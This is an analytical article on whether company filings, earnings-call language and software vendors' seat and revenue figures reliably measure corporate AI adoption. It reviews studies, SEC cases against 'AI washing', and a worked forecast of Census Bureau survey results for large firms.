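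Karasan's model makes the opposite mistake, missing 43% of the passages that described use. Any count based on its labels alone would be far too low, so Karasan corrected the count by hand. The model wrongly accepted only 2.7% of the passages that did not describe use, which would give a 13% chance of at least one wrong acceptance among five such passages.

### Six times the talk, three times the use

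Karasan examined whether companies' reports of actually using AI had kept up with their talk about it. He collected about 33,000 filings from 2017 to 2025 by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 at some point in those years. A keyword search found 26,279 usable passages about AI.

| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3 times |
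| Passages on operational use per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3 times |
| Operational share | 25.76% | 13.45% | −12.31 points |

Passages describing current use of AI grew more slowly than AI passages overall. If a quarter of AI passages had still described current use in the later period, there would have been 48 such passages per 100 filings, but there were 25. About 89% of the additional passages did not describe current use, and most of those were general statements, risk warnings, or passages too vague to classify. The share describing plans barely changed, at 6% to 7%.

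Everest, an insurer, warned in a 2024 filing that new rules for technologies such as AI would probably raise its costs. This is a general mention of AI, and it doesn't show whether Everest uses the technology.

The audit correction works like an opinion poll of the model's mistakes. The model labeled 3,049 of the 26,279 passages as operational, or 11.60%. Karasan then had 1,000 passages checked by hand. The first 200 simply replaced the model's labels. The other 800 were a random sample drawn from 150 groups, and each of them stood for the unchecked passages in its group. If the audit covered ten passages from a group of 200, for example, each one counted as 20. The results implied that about 590 of the model's 3,049 operational labels were wrong, and that it had missed about 1,886 operational passages:

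3,049 − 590 + 1,886 = 4,345

That is 16.53% of all passages, plus or minus 2.5 points. The correction raised the estimated level by more than 40% but barely changed the trend. The operational share also fell by about half using the model's labels alone, from 18.41% to 9.33%.

Karasan calls this pattern dilution, as opposed to displacement. Suppose an annual report from Calder Mutual, the invented insurer, had four passages on AI, one of which described a system in use, and a later report had 24, three of which did. This would be dilution, because the operational share would fall from 25% to 12.5% even though Calder reported three times as much use. If none of the 24 passages described a working system, general talk would have displaced the reports of use.

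The distinction matters because one would expect displacement if companies were talking about AI instead of using it. Dilution is compatible with real growth in use, provided that the other things lawyers and executives feel they should say about AI grow even faster. The same fall appears in annual reports alone, and it remains when the mix of industries and filing types is held constant, so a shift toward wordier industries doesn't explain it.

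In the yearly figures, AI talk rose before operational passages did. AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings in 2023, while operational passages stayed at about 9. Operational passages then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. A single episode is a weak basis for treating talk as a leading indicator.

The study counts passages, not companies or systems, so a company that describes one chatbot in four places counts four times. The keyword search misses AI that a company describes in other words or never mentions. The checking by hand was also not fully independent, because an AI-assisted review changed some of the annotations for 68 of the first 200 passages, and Karasan used all 1,000 to improve the classifier's instructions. But an alternative set of annotations for 300 passages gave an overall share of 15.73%, so these choices probably matter little for the main result.

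More basically, companies have no reason to report ordinary purchases. Calder's AI seats cost it $360,000 a year, too little to interest an insurer's shareholders. Filings therefore likely omit much of what enterprise software vendors sell. Companies may also stop mentioning AI as it becomes routine, just as they don't tell investors today that their staff use email.

### Gains that lie ahead

Most of the added AI talk on earnings calls is about the future. The St. Louis Fed searched about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 American companies for words such as "productive" and "efficiency," then used a language model to identify the sentences that concerned a company's productivity, which numbered about 911,000. By the end of 2025, roughly 15% of such sentences mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

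About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity referred to future gains. Executives hold earnings calls partly to discuss the future, and about three quarters of the productivity sentences that didn't mention AI were also forward-looking. The share was therefore about 20 percentage points higher for sentences that mentioned AI.

If these proportions held at the end of 2025, fewer than 1% of all productivity sentences described a gain from AI that companies had already made or were making (15% × 5%). About 21% described such a gain from other sources (85% × 25%), or about 28 sentences for every one about AI. The forward-looking proportion was about the same in 2025 as in 2023. If AI's benefits were arriving on schedule, companies should have been reporting some of the gains they promised in 2023 by then.

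The law may be part of the reason. Since 1995, American companies have had some protection from private lawsuits over forecasts if they include meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover false statements about what a system does today. An executive who isn't sure how much time an AI agent saves therefore takes less legal risk by predicting large savings than by claiming them now.

Tone is even less informative than timing. Speakers described productivity as rising in 95% of the AI sentences, compared with 75% of other sentences. Because the tone of the AI sentences is almost always positive, it can't distinguish companies that benefit from AI from those that don't.

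### What the employment result validates

If text labels identify real adopters, those companies might develop differently from others. Rice and Guerrini tested this on 13,331 listed companies with financial data. They paired 1,296 adopters with companies that never became AI-positive but were in the same sector and had similar size, growth and profit margins over the two years before. They compared how employment growth changed in each pair after the adopter's second consecutive AI-positive quarter.

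After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, adopters' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than expected from their matched companies. For an adopter with 10,000 employees, that means about 70 fewer jobs after a year. Before ChatGPT, the difference was 0.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Rice and Guerrini interpret this as a sign that AI has begun to replace workers. But the two estimates differ by only 0.35 points, less than the margin of error on either one. There is decent evidence that adopters grew more slowly after 2022, though much weaker evidence that ChatGPT changed anything.

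The labels also measure less than the word "adoption" suggests. A company that launches a small pilot in the spring and says in the summer that it is investing in AI is permanently labeled an adopter, even if hardly any of its employees use AI. Such a company may have reached only the access or payment stage in the chain from capability to jobs, so automation can't easily explain slower hiring there.

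Investment in AI can slow hiring directly, because a company that spends heavily on it may look for savings elsewhere, as Microsoft reportedly did to help fund its data centers. Its headcount would then fall whether or not the AI does any employee's work. Technology companies in the United States do show the largest effect, but a smaller one remains when they are excluded.

The result does suggest the labels contain some information. If the model had picked companies at random, adopters and their matches should have grown at about the same rate. Employment in the two groups also followed similar paths before adoption, so the adopters were not already shrinking. But the information may not be about AI use. A new chief executive who plans to cut costs is likely to mention AI when announcing the cuts, and matching on past growth can't detect the plan before it is announced. Interest rates were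 also rising after 2022, which may have hurt companies that talk about AI more than it hurt their matches.

Other measures produce different results for jobs. *Research in Commotion* (Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, found no significant effect of AI discussion on employment. The BCG Henderson Institute found that between 2022 and 2025, headcount grew 3 percentage points a year faster at the companies it considers leaders in AI adoption than at the median company.

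Selection probably explains much of BCG's result. Companies that adopt AI tend to be larger and to have been growing faster already, and BCG compares its leaders with the median company. In Rice and Guerrini's draft, AI adoption had almost no measured effect on employment growth until they matched similar companies, and then a drop appeared. The drop was 1.1 points when a single mention counted as adoption and 1.9 points when mentions in two consecutive quarters were required. Because the results vary this much with the method, employment data can't show whether a text measure has identified the real adopters.

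### Talk compared with money and staff

A more direct test is whether companies that talk about AI also spend money on it or hire people for it. Wen and Guo (2026) tested this on listed Chinese companies from 2018 to mid-2025 in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, measuring action by AI patents, investment in AI assets and the pay of key technical staff. AI talk did not predict later action. They also describe earlier research on listed American companies, in which past AI talk barely predicted later investment in AI staff.

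Both results are somewhat less damaging than they sound. Wen and Guo's measure of rhetoric multiplies the frequency of AI keywords by a score for how exaggerated the company's slides look. Because it is designed to find hype, its failure to predict investment is weak evidence about plain statements of use. Patents and AI specialists are also poor signs of adoption among companies that buy their AI. Calder, for example, can give an assistant to 1,000 employees without filing a patent or hiring a machine-learning engineer.

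The findings are still a good reason to distrust Rice and Guerrini's figures for China. Their labels put sustained adoption at about 86% of the Chinese companies in the sample, twice the American rate of 43%. Some of that gap may reflect which Chinese companies hold earnings calls, but Wen and Guo's results suggest that some of it comes from companies talking about AI they haven't adopted.

Soto found a closer connection between companies' language and their spending and valuations. He scored earnings calls by how closely their language resembled that of influential computer science papers. When a company's score rose sharply, its capital spending grew faster for about a year. Investors also valued companies with high scores more highly, while counting the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" added no information about valuations.

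Soto's measure is better at finding companies that develop AI than companies that use it. The highest scores went to companies such as C3, which sells AI software, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips. A bank that gave every employee an AI assistant and described it in plain English would score low.

*AI Disclosure Dynamics in Large Global Corporations* (Galani, 2026) found no material link between how often companies mentioned AI and short-term changes in their revenue, profit or employment. The study covers reports from 2020 to 2024 by 300 of the world's largest companies.

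BCG cites a Financial Times count in which 75% of S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI on earnings calls in the past year, and 87% of the mentions were wholly positive. By BCG's own outside-in measure, only 6% of the companies it studied were adoption leaders. Comparing the 75% with the 6% overstates the gap between talk and adoption, because a company can use AI every day without being a leader. The Census Bureau's survey found that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in autumn 2026.

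Executives who exaggerate may be hoping for a higher share price. In Wen and Guo's data, companies with the most exaggerated talk outperformed for three to six months and then underperformed over the following six. FactSet's data show little sign that the typical company gains from mentioning AI. Between the end of 2025 and June 2026, shares of S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI rose by 13.1% on average, compared with 7.7% for the rest, but a few big winners pulled up that average. The median rise was 5.5% for companies that mentioned AI and 6.2% for the rest.

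### When companies lie about AI

AI washing means overstating a company's AI products, use or results to investors or customers. Much of it is legal, because vague enthusiasm is hard to prove false. The SEC and the Justice Department have pursued companies and founders whose claims were specific enough to check.

| Date | Company | Claim at issue | Penalty or charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 18, 2024 | Delphia, an investment adviser | That it used clients' data in AI to choose investments | Settled with the SEC for $225,000 |
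| March 18, 2024 | Global Predictions, an investment adviser | That it was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | Settled with the SEC for $175,000 |
| June 11, 2024 | Joonko, a recruitment startup | False numbers of customers and candidates, and false revenue | SEC lawsuit and criminal fraud charges against the founder |
| January 14, 2025 | Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | That its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | SEC order to stop violations, without a fine |
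| April 9, 2025 | Nate, a shopping app | That AI completed customers' purchases | SEC lawsuit and criminal fraud charges against the founder |

Two of these cases concern how much work AI does without people, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. The SEC found that employees had to step in on the vast majority of orders that Presto's product handled. Prosecutors alleged that Nate's true automation rate was effectively zero, and that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases while investors put in more than $42 million.

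No text classifier would have caught either company, because both said that a named AI system was doing a specific job at the time, which satisfies Karasan's rule. Careful classification can separate plans from reports of use, but it can't show whether the reports are true.

The cases don't show how common such lies are, because regulators choose cases they can prove, and these five companies were small. Apart from the criminal charges, the penalties were modest, so a large vendor probably worries more about shareholder lawsuits. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls for the SEC to enforce the rules against AI washing and to require a permanent AI section in every annual report. Such a section would make companies easier to compare, but it would also immediately multiply the number of AI passages without any change in AI use. Forecasters would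 then have to start a new series, as they did when the Census Bureau changed its question.

### How well careful classification does

Researchers who build classifiers can reply that most of these faults come from crude counting, and that a careful reading of the text gives a usable signal. The best test so far is *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to read the AI passages in each company's annual report and score the company from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5, and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected it to pay off. In 2022, only 5% scored 4 or 5.

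Yu and colleagues found that the average score in each industry had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey for 2023–24 and 0.87 with Ramp's payment records for 2025. The scores therefore account for about 58% of the variation between industries in the survey and 76% in the payments. This agreement is impressive, given that the Census Bureau and Ramp mostly cover much smaller companies. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) similarly compares earnings calls with job advertisements that mention generative AI, and also finds consistent patterns across industries.

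Ranking industries is a fairly easy test, however, because a simple keyword count would probably also put software near the top and food near the bottom. In Yu and colleagues' data, 70% of software and services companies got the top score of 5, and many of those companies sell AI. Technology companies made up about two thirds of the companies that scored 5. Only about 4% of non-technology companies did, which is a better guide to how far AI has spread among large buyers.

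Some of the scores are also debatable. FedEx got a 4 for a passage in which it said that AI and other technology were "creating new opportunities" for efficiency and that it was testing robots to sort small packages. Under the scale's wording, a test of robots looks more like a 2 or a 3.

Growth over time is a harder test, and the results are mixed. The share of companies that Yu and colleagues scored 4 or 5 rose about fourfold between 2022 and 2025, and Karasan's operational passages per filing also rose about fourfold. This agreement is encouraging, although both studies rely largely on the same annual reports. Between 2023 and 2025, Karasan's measure grew 4.5-fold, while the share of firms reporting AI use in the Census Bureau's old series grew 2.7-fold. Karasan's measure may have grown faster because companies that already used AI began to describe more of their uses.

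Rice and Guerrini's results also give some support to careful classification. If wrong labels were hiding a real difference between adopters and other companies, stricter labels should increase the estimated difference. When they accepted only labels with a confidence of at least 90, the estimated drop in employment growth over the whole period rose from 1.4 to 2.7 points. But the stricter rule left only 633 matched pairs, and it favors companies with the most ambitious AI programs, where one would expect larger effects anyway.

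Forecasters care most about whether a text measure predicts adoption. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* used companies' statements to predict which of them would later publish AI patents. The three-way classification fitted the data better than keywords did for the companies used to build the model, but predicted no better than keywords for other companies. Patents are a poor stand-in for adoption, so this result isn't decisive, but no study here shows a text measure improving a forecast of AI use.

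The reply is therefore partly right. Careful classification removes most of the false hits and gives a reasonable picture of which industries are ahead and whether reported use is growing. It doesn't give a reliable adoption rate, because the rate depends heavily on whether pilots, investment and products for sale count as adoption. A forecaster using it should count only statements of current use by companies outside the technology sector, and keep the definition fixed. Someone also needs to check a fresh sample by hand every year, because the causes of error have changed over time. Karasan's audit covered 1,000 passages, which one person could read in a couple of weeks.

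## Whether disclosures move before surveys and labor data

Companies sign contracts before they deploy software, and usually deploy it before they change their staffing. Any early warning in vendors' figures has to come from this order of events, because vendors don't publish sooner than the Census Bureau.

### Who publishes first

Microsoft reported its September 2026 quarter 28 days after it ended, and Salesforce reported its October quarter after 32 days. The Census Bureau takes only 18 days to release data from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Salesforce's December 2 results covered business up to October 31. The Bureau released new survey data on December 3, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). On the usual timetable, those data ran to November 15.

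The difference is larger than it looks, because vendors report only once a quarter. Counting from the end of the quarter, Microsoft's latest results are 28 days old when they appear and about 120 days old just before the next results, or 74 days old on average. The average for the BTOS is 25 days. Unless a contract comes more than seven weeks before the use it leads to, the use will usually show up in the survey first.

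Many contracts are probably signed before their effects appear in surveys and labor data. Two months after Calder Mutual, the invented insurer, signed its contract, it had deployed only 400 of its 1,000 seats. Any effect on staffing would take longer, since Calder would first have to see which tasks the AI could take over and then wait for clerks to leave or for the next budget.

But the BTOS measures only whether a firm uses AI at all. If Calder's employees were already using free chatbots and the person who filled in the form knew it, Calder counted as an adopter before it bought any seats. Big software buyers are also a small share of firms. By Allen's figures, 0.9% of American firms have at least 250 employees, and by Willison's averages, 40.7% of those already use AI. If all the others started, the national rate would rise by only about half a percentage point (0.9% × 59.3%). A record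 quarter for Copilot could therefore leave the national rate almost unchanged, so it is fairer to test disclosures against the rate for large firms.

### A fair test

A forecaster can run a simple version of the Granger test in five steps:

1. Choose the target in advance, including the exact question, the size of firm and the dates.
2. Record each vendor figure as the company first published it. For July's AWUs, that means 3.2 billion and not the restated 4 billion.
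3. Forecast the target from its own past.
4. Make a second forecast by the same method, with the vendor metric added.
5. Compare both with later quarters that played no part in building them.

A simple score is

gain = 1 − (average error with the metric ÷ average error without it)

A gain of 0.2 means that using the metric made the forecaster's errors a fifth smaller, and a negative gain means that using it made them larger.

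The forecast made without the metric is fairly hard to improve on. The table shows 12-week averages of the BTOS readings that Kent Applied has collected. Each trend forecast assumes the rate will rise as much as it did over the previous 12 weeks.

| Twelve weeks ending | Firms using AI | Trend forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | 17.85% | – | – |
| April 19, 2026 | 18.88% | – | – |
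| July 12, 2026 | 20.75% | 19.92% | 0.83 points |
| October 4, 2026 | 23.27% | 22.62% | 0.65 points |

The trend forecast was off by about 0.7 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.2. A vendor metric that is more accurate than the no-change forecast but not the trend forecast shows only that AI use is rising.

### What three seat counts can establish

Microsoft published Copilot seat counts of 15, 20 and 30 million in January, April and July, each close to the start of one of these 12-week periods. Their correlation of 0.995 with the survey averages that followed is weak evidence of a lead, because any series that rose steadily through 2026 would correlate about as closely. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.996 with the same averages.

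The usual remedy for a common trend is to compare changes instead of levels, but three counts yield only two changes. Copilot gained 5 million seats before AI use rose by 1.87 points, and 10 million before it rose by 2.52 points. This equation fits both perfectly:

rise in AI use = 1.22 + 0.13 × millions of seats gained

An equation based on almost any other series would fit equally well, because a straight line can always pass through two points. The first real test would have been to predict the next rise from the October seat count, but Microsoft did not publish that count. Agentforce ARR is little better. It has four values, which give three changes, and the last change includes the effect of a new definition.

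More quarters would help, but only if the forecaster chose the metric beforehand. A useless metric has roughly an even chance of improving the forecast in any one quarter, so it has about a one-in-eight chance of doing so three quarters in a row and a one-in-32 chance of doing so five in a row. Five in a row is therefore decent evidence for a single metric. But if a forecaster tries ten useless metrics, there is about a 27% chance that at least one will improve the forecast five quarters in a row, assuming their results are independent.

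### The forecast that firms already make

A vendor metric also has to predict AI use better than firms' own six-month expectations in the BTOS. According to TechInformed, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared these expectations with actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, expectations were much closer to outcomes.

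| When firms answered | Expected use in six months | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | About 6.6% | About 6.0% |
| Early 2025 | About 9% | About 9% |
| Late October 2025 | 14% | Unknown, because the question changed |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 20% | Just over 21% |
| Late April 2026 | 23.0% | 24.2% to 25.0% |

The first expectation comes from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), and the outcome follows from the yearly gains that Yu and colleagues report. The second row comes from Allen, and the fourth comes from TechInformed.

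Subtracting half a point to correct for firms' early optimism would have made the recent forecasts less accurate. Still, the errors are small, and no vendor metric has a comparable record.

Nobody can say whether the 14% in the October 2025 row was a good forecast, because the target changed. A test therefore needs a rule for handling such changes.

### What earlier technologies show

Because there is so little data on AI, older technologies may offer some guidance. *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) tracks 29 of them, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, through earnings calls and online job advertisements. The share of companies that mentioned a technology on their calls moved closely with the share of job advertisements that mentioned it (correlation 0.81).

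This suggests that executives' talk reflects something real, but Bloom and colleagues found that the two grew "in tandem," not that talk came first. Their data are yearly, so a lead of one or two quarters could easily go undetected. They also selected phrases that had become at least ten times as common on earnings calls as in 2002, which leaves out any technology that firms adopted without much discussion.

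They dated each technology's emergence to the first year in which mentions reached 10% of their eventual peak. This is a reasonable way to study past technologies, but it doesn't work for forecasting because the peak is known only after it has passed. If AI mentions double again next year, AI's emergence date could move later.

Companies can also mention a technology less while they keep using it. Mentions of touchscreens and of RFID, the radio tags that shops and warehouses use to track goods, rose and then fell, probably because these technologies had become ordinary. Employers kept asking for GPS skills after executives had largely stopped mentioning GPS. A fall in AI mentions would therefore be weak evidence that firms were giving up on AI.

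*The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 1,286 technologies and 51 million job advertisements. How often executives mentioned a technology accounted for 57% of the variation in how often job advertisements mentioned it. The comparison uses totals for the whole period, so it also can't show whether executives or job advertisements mentioned a technology first.

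Patents come early. By the study's measure, machine learning took off in patents in 1994, but a lead of decades is too long to help predict the next quarter. The study also found that jobs involving a new technology spread slowly across the country. Their geographic concentration fell by 18.5% in the first ten years, and at that pace, they would take more than 50 years to spread out fully.

AI assistants may spread faster, because a firm in a small town can buy one without hiring a specialist. Kalyani and colleagues acknowledge that employers stop naming a technology in job advertisements once everyone takes it for granted, and that the advertisements don't show the jobs it destroys.

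Cloud computing is probably the closest precedent for enterprise AI, since many of the same vendors sold it to the same customers and reported its revenue every quarter. But there seems to be no published study comparing cloud revenue with later surveys of cloud use. *Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity* found that American companies became more productive when they adopted the cloud, but it identified adopters by their demand for workers with cloud skills.

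No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test software vendors' AI disclosures against later surveys or employment data either, although several come close. Across industries, the correlation between Yu and colleagues' scores of annual reports and Ramp's payment records rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. Each correlation compares scores and payments from the same year. Companies file their annual reports after the year ends, when Ramp has already published most of its monthly figures for that year.

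*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) tests whether a stock-market measure of each company's exposure to AI predicts how often managers will mention AI over the next six months, so it treats disclosures as the later signal rather than the earlier one. When the study used only general AI exposure to predict mentions on earnings calls, one of six estimates was statistically significant, and only at the most lenient level.

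### Whether disclosures come before job losses

Rice and Guerrini provide the best evidence that any kind of disclosure precedes changes in employment. They found slower hiring among companies that talk about using AI. Employment growth was about one percentage point lower within a year of a company's second consecutive AI-positive quarter, and the gap lasted for at least three years. They found no gap beforehand.

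This order fits a leading indicator, but part of the delay comes from how the study measures growth, which is by comparing each quarter's employment with a year earlier. If a company stopped hiring on the day of its earnings call, the full effect on that figure would take four quarters to appear. The study also measures an average effect in past data, and doesn't test whether reading the calls at the time could have predicted employment better than looking only at each company's earlier growth.

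AI's effect on employment across the whole economy may be too small to test. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. Across the roughly 135 million private-sector jobs in the United States, that would be about 26,000 jobs a month, well within the usual revisions to monthly payroll figures. Even the direction is in dispute, because employees in the same study expected a 0.5% increase.

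The Census Bureau's question about AI's effect on a firm's employment is no better a target, because the Bureau has asked it only twice. In Tabarrok's comparison, the share of firms reporting that AI had reduced their employment fell slightly between the two surveys, while vendors' AI sales grew rapidly. A group of young workers highly exposed to AI, such as programmers in their early twenties, is a more promising target if the forecaster names the group before looking at the data.

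### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to predict the share of American firms with at least 250 employees that will report AI use in the BTOS, averaged over the six surveys covering January 25 to April 18, 2027. If the Census Bureau keeps to its timetable, it will publish the last of these results on May 6.

The forecaster starts with the trend. By Willison's averages, the share rose from about 30% in late January 2026 to 40.7% in early October, a gain of 10.7 points in 36 weeks. At that pace, it would rise another 8.3 points in the next 28 weeks, to 49.0%.

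The next step is to bring in the Copilot seat counts. Turning seats directly into firms would require knowing how many seats are in the United States, how many each customer buys, and how many customers are new to AI. Microsoft publishes none of this. But if those factors were stable, the forecaster could scale the earlier rise by the change in seat sales:

next rise = 8.3 × (G₁ ÷ G₀) × P × N

Here G₀ is the number of seats Copilot gained in the six months to March 2026, and G₁ is the number gained in the six months to September. P corrects for changes in price, and N corrects for changes in the share of buyers who are new to AI. The formula assumes firms start using AI about six months after buying seats.

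G₀ is about 10 million. Copilot gained another 10 million seats in the spring of 2026 and an unknown number in the summer. If we guess 5 million for the summer, G₁ is 15 million, or about 1.5 times G₀. The forecast before any corrections would then be 53.2%, since 8.3 × 1.5 is about 12.5.

Microsoft has not announced a new definition of a paid seat, so the main problem with the series itself is the missing October count. Copilot could have gained anywhere from no seats to 10 million over the summer.

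The E7 bundle may account for up to 10 million of the new seats, including some at firms that mostly wanted the other products. Subtracting 5 million seats lowers G₁ to 10 million, the same as G₀.

Discounts also became common during this period. If the average price fell by 10% and customers kept the same budgets, each would buy about 11% more seats. A given number of new seats would then come from about 10% fewer customers, so P is 0.9.

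There were also fewer large firms not yet using AI. According to Yu and colleagues, 35.3% of large firms were using AI in late March and 64.7% weren't. By October, the share not using it had fallen about 8%, to 59.3%, so N is 0.92.

The forecaster doesn't need to correct for AI companies here, since the labs employ thousands of people rather than millions. If the forecaster had started from Microsoft's AI revenue, this would be the largest correction, because about two thirds of that revenue comes from OpenAI.

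With all the corrections, the next rise is 6.9 points and the forecast is 47.6%. The table shows how the forecast changes when one assumption changes and the others stay at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low, middle and high case | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Seats gained in the summer | 0, 5 or 10 million | 44.1%, 47.6% or 51.0% |
| Bundled seats to subtract | 10, 5 or 0 million | 44.1%, 47.6% or 51.0% |
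| Fall in average price | 20%, 10% or none | 46.8%, 47.6% or 48.3% |
| Fall in the share of buyers new to AI | 50%, 8% or none | 44.4%, 47.6% or 48.2% |
| AI-company customers | No correction | 47.6% |

The forecast would be 40.7%, or no growth at all, if every assumption took its low value, and 57.3% if every assumption took its high value. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and if their errors are independent, the range is roughly 42% to 53%.

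A reasonable prediction is 48%, which is between the trend and the seat-based forecast. There is perhaps an 80% chance that the result falls between 43% and 53%. A result below 43% would suggest that adoption among large firms had slowed sharply, regardless of Microsoft's seat figures. If the Census Bureau changes its question again before April 18, the forecaster should void the prediction. The switch to "Super Intelligence" falls between the last average used here and the target period, but it seems to have had little effect.

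This prediction could be refuted, but it can't show whether the seat counts helped. The seat-based forecast is only 1.4 points below the trend, and even an average of six surveys has a margin of error of about 2 points, since by Allen's figures about 440 large firms reply to each survey. Telling which method was better would take many such forecasts or a much larger disagreement between the two.

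Seat counts aren't worth using to forecast the share of all firms that use AI. That share averaged 24.1% over the 12 weeks to November 1, up 2.7 points from the previous 12 weeks. Two more rises of that size would bring it to 29.4% for the same weeks of early 2027. A forecast made this way in April 2026 would have been 2.3 points too low for the 12 weeks to October 4, so a sensible range is 27% to 32%.

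### Combining sources with different biases

Copilot seats count people and the headline BTOS figure counts firms, so a forecaster has to put them in the same units before combining them. Weighting Willison's adoption rate for each size of firm by that group's share of employment in Allen's note shows that about 34% of employees worked at firms that reported using AI in early autumn 2026, compared with about 23% of firms.

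Averaging figures from many vendors reduces only the errors that are independent. If Microsoft's figure is too high because of a bundle and SAP's is too low because it left out a product, the errors partly cancel. But vendors share many errors. They count contracts instead of use and sell mainly to large companies, often the same ones. They are also all inclined to stop publishing a metric when its growth slows.

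Suppose each vendor's estimate of growth in AI use has a typical error of 20 percentage points, and any two vendors' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of m vendors is

20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m)

If the vendors' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging ten vendors cuts the error from 20 points to 6.3. If ρ is 0.5, averaging ten vendors cuts the error only to 14.8 points, and averaging 100 cuts it only to 14.2. Adding one survey with a typical error of 15 points, independent of the vendors' errors, would reduce the ten-vendor error to about 10.5 points, a larger improvement than adding another 90 vendors.

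The worked forecast has the same problem. The trend and seat-based forecasts both start from the 8.3-point rise, so if the survey overstated that rise by chance, both would be too high. Their agreement is so far weaker evidence than it appears, and averaging them doesn't reduce the error they share.

Sources with opposite biases can be more useful together, as long as the direction of each bias is known. The BTOS probably understates how many firms use AI in any form because, as Bonney and colleagues warn, it can miss minor or embedded uses. Ramp's index probably overstates the number because its customers tend to adopt technology early. The true rate in autumn 2026 was probably between the Census Bureau's 25% and Ramp's 57%, a wide range but one based on two independent sources. If the two figures converged over several quarters without any change in method, the forecaster could narrow the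 range.

When a vendor's figure suddenly diverges from a survey, the forecaster should first check whether the vendor changed its definition, price or packaging, or whether the survey's wording changed. If nothing changed, the survey should usually get more weight for the current level of AI use. The vendor's figure may still help predict AI use in the coming months, but a forecaster should give it little weight until it has predicted better than the trend alone over several quarters.
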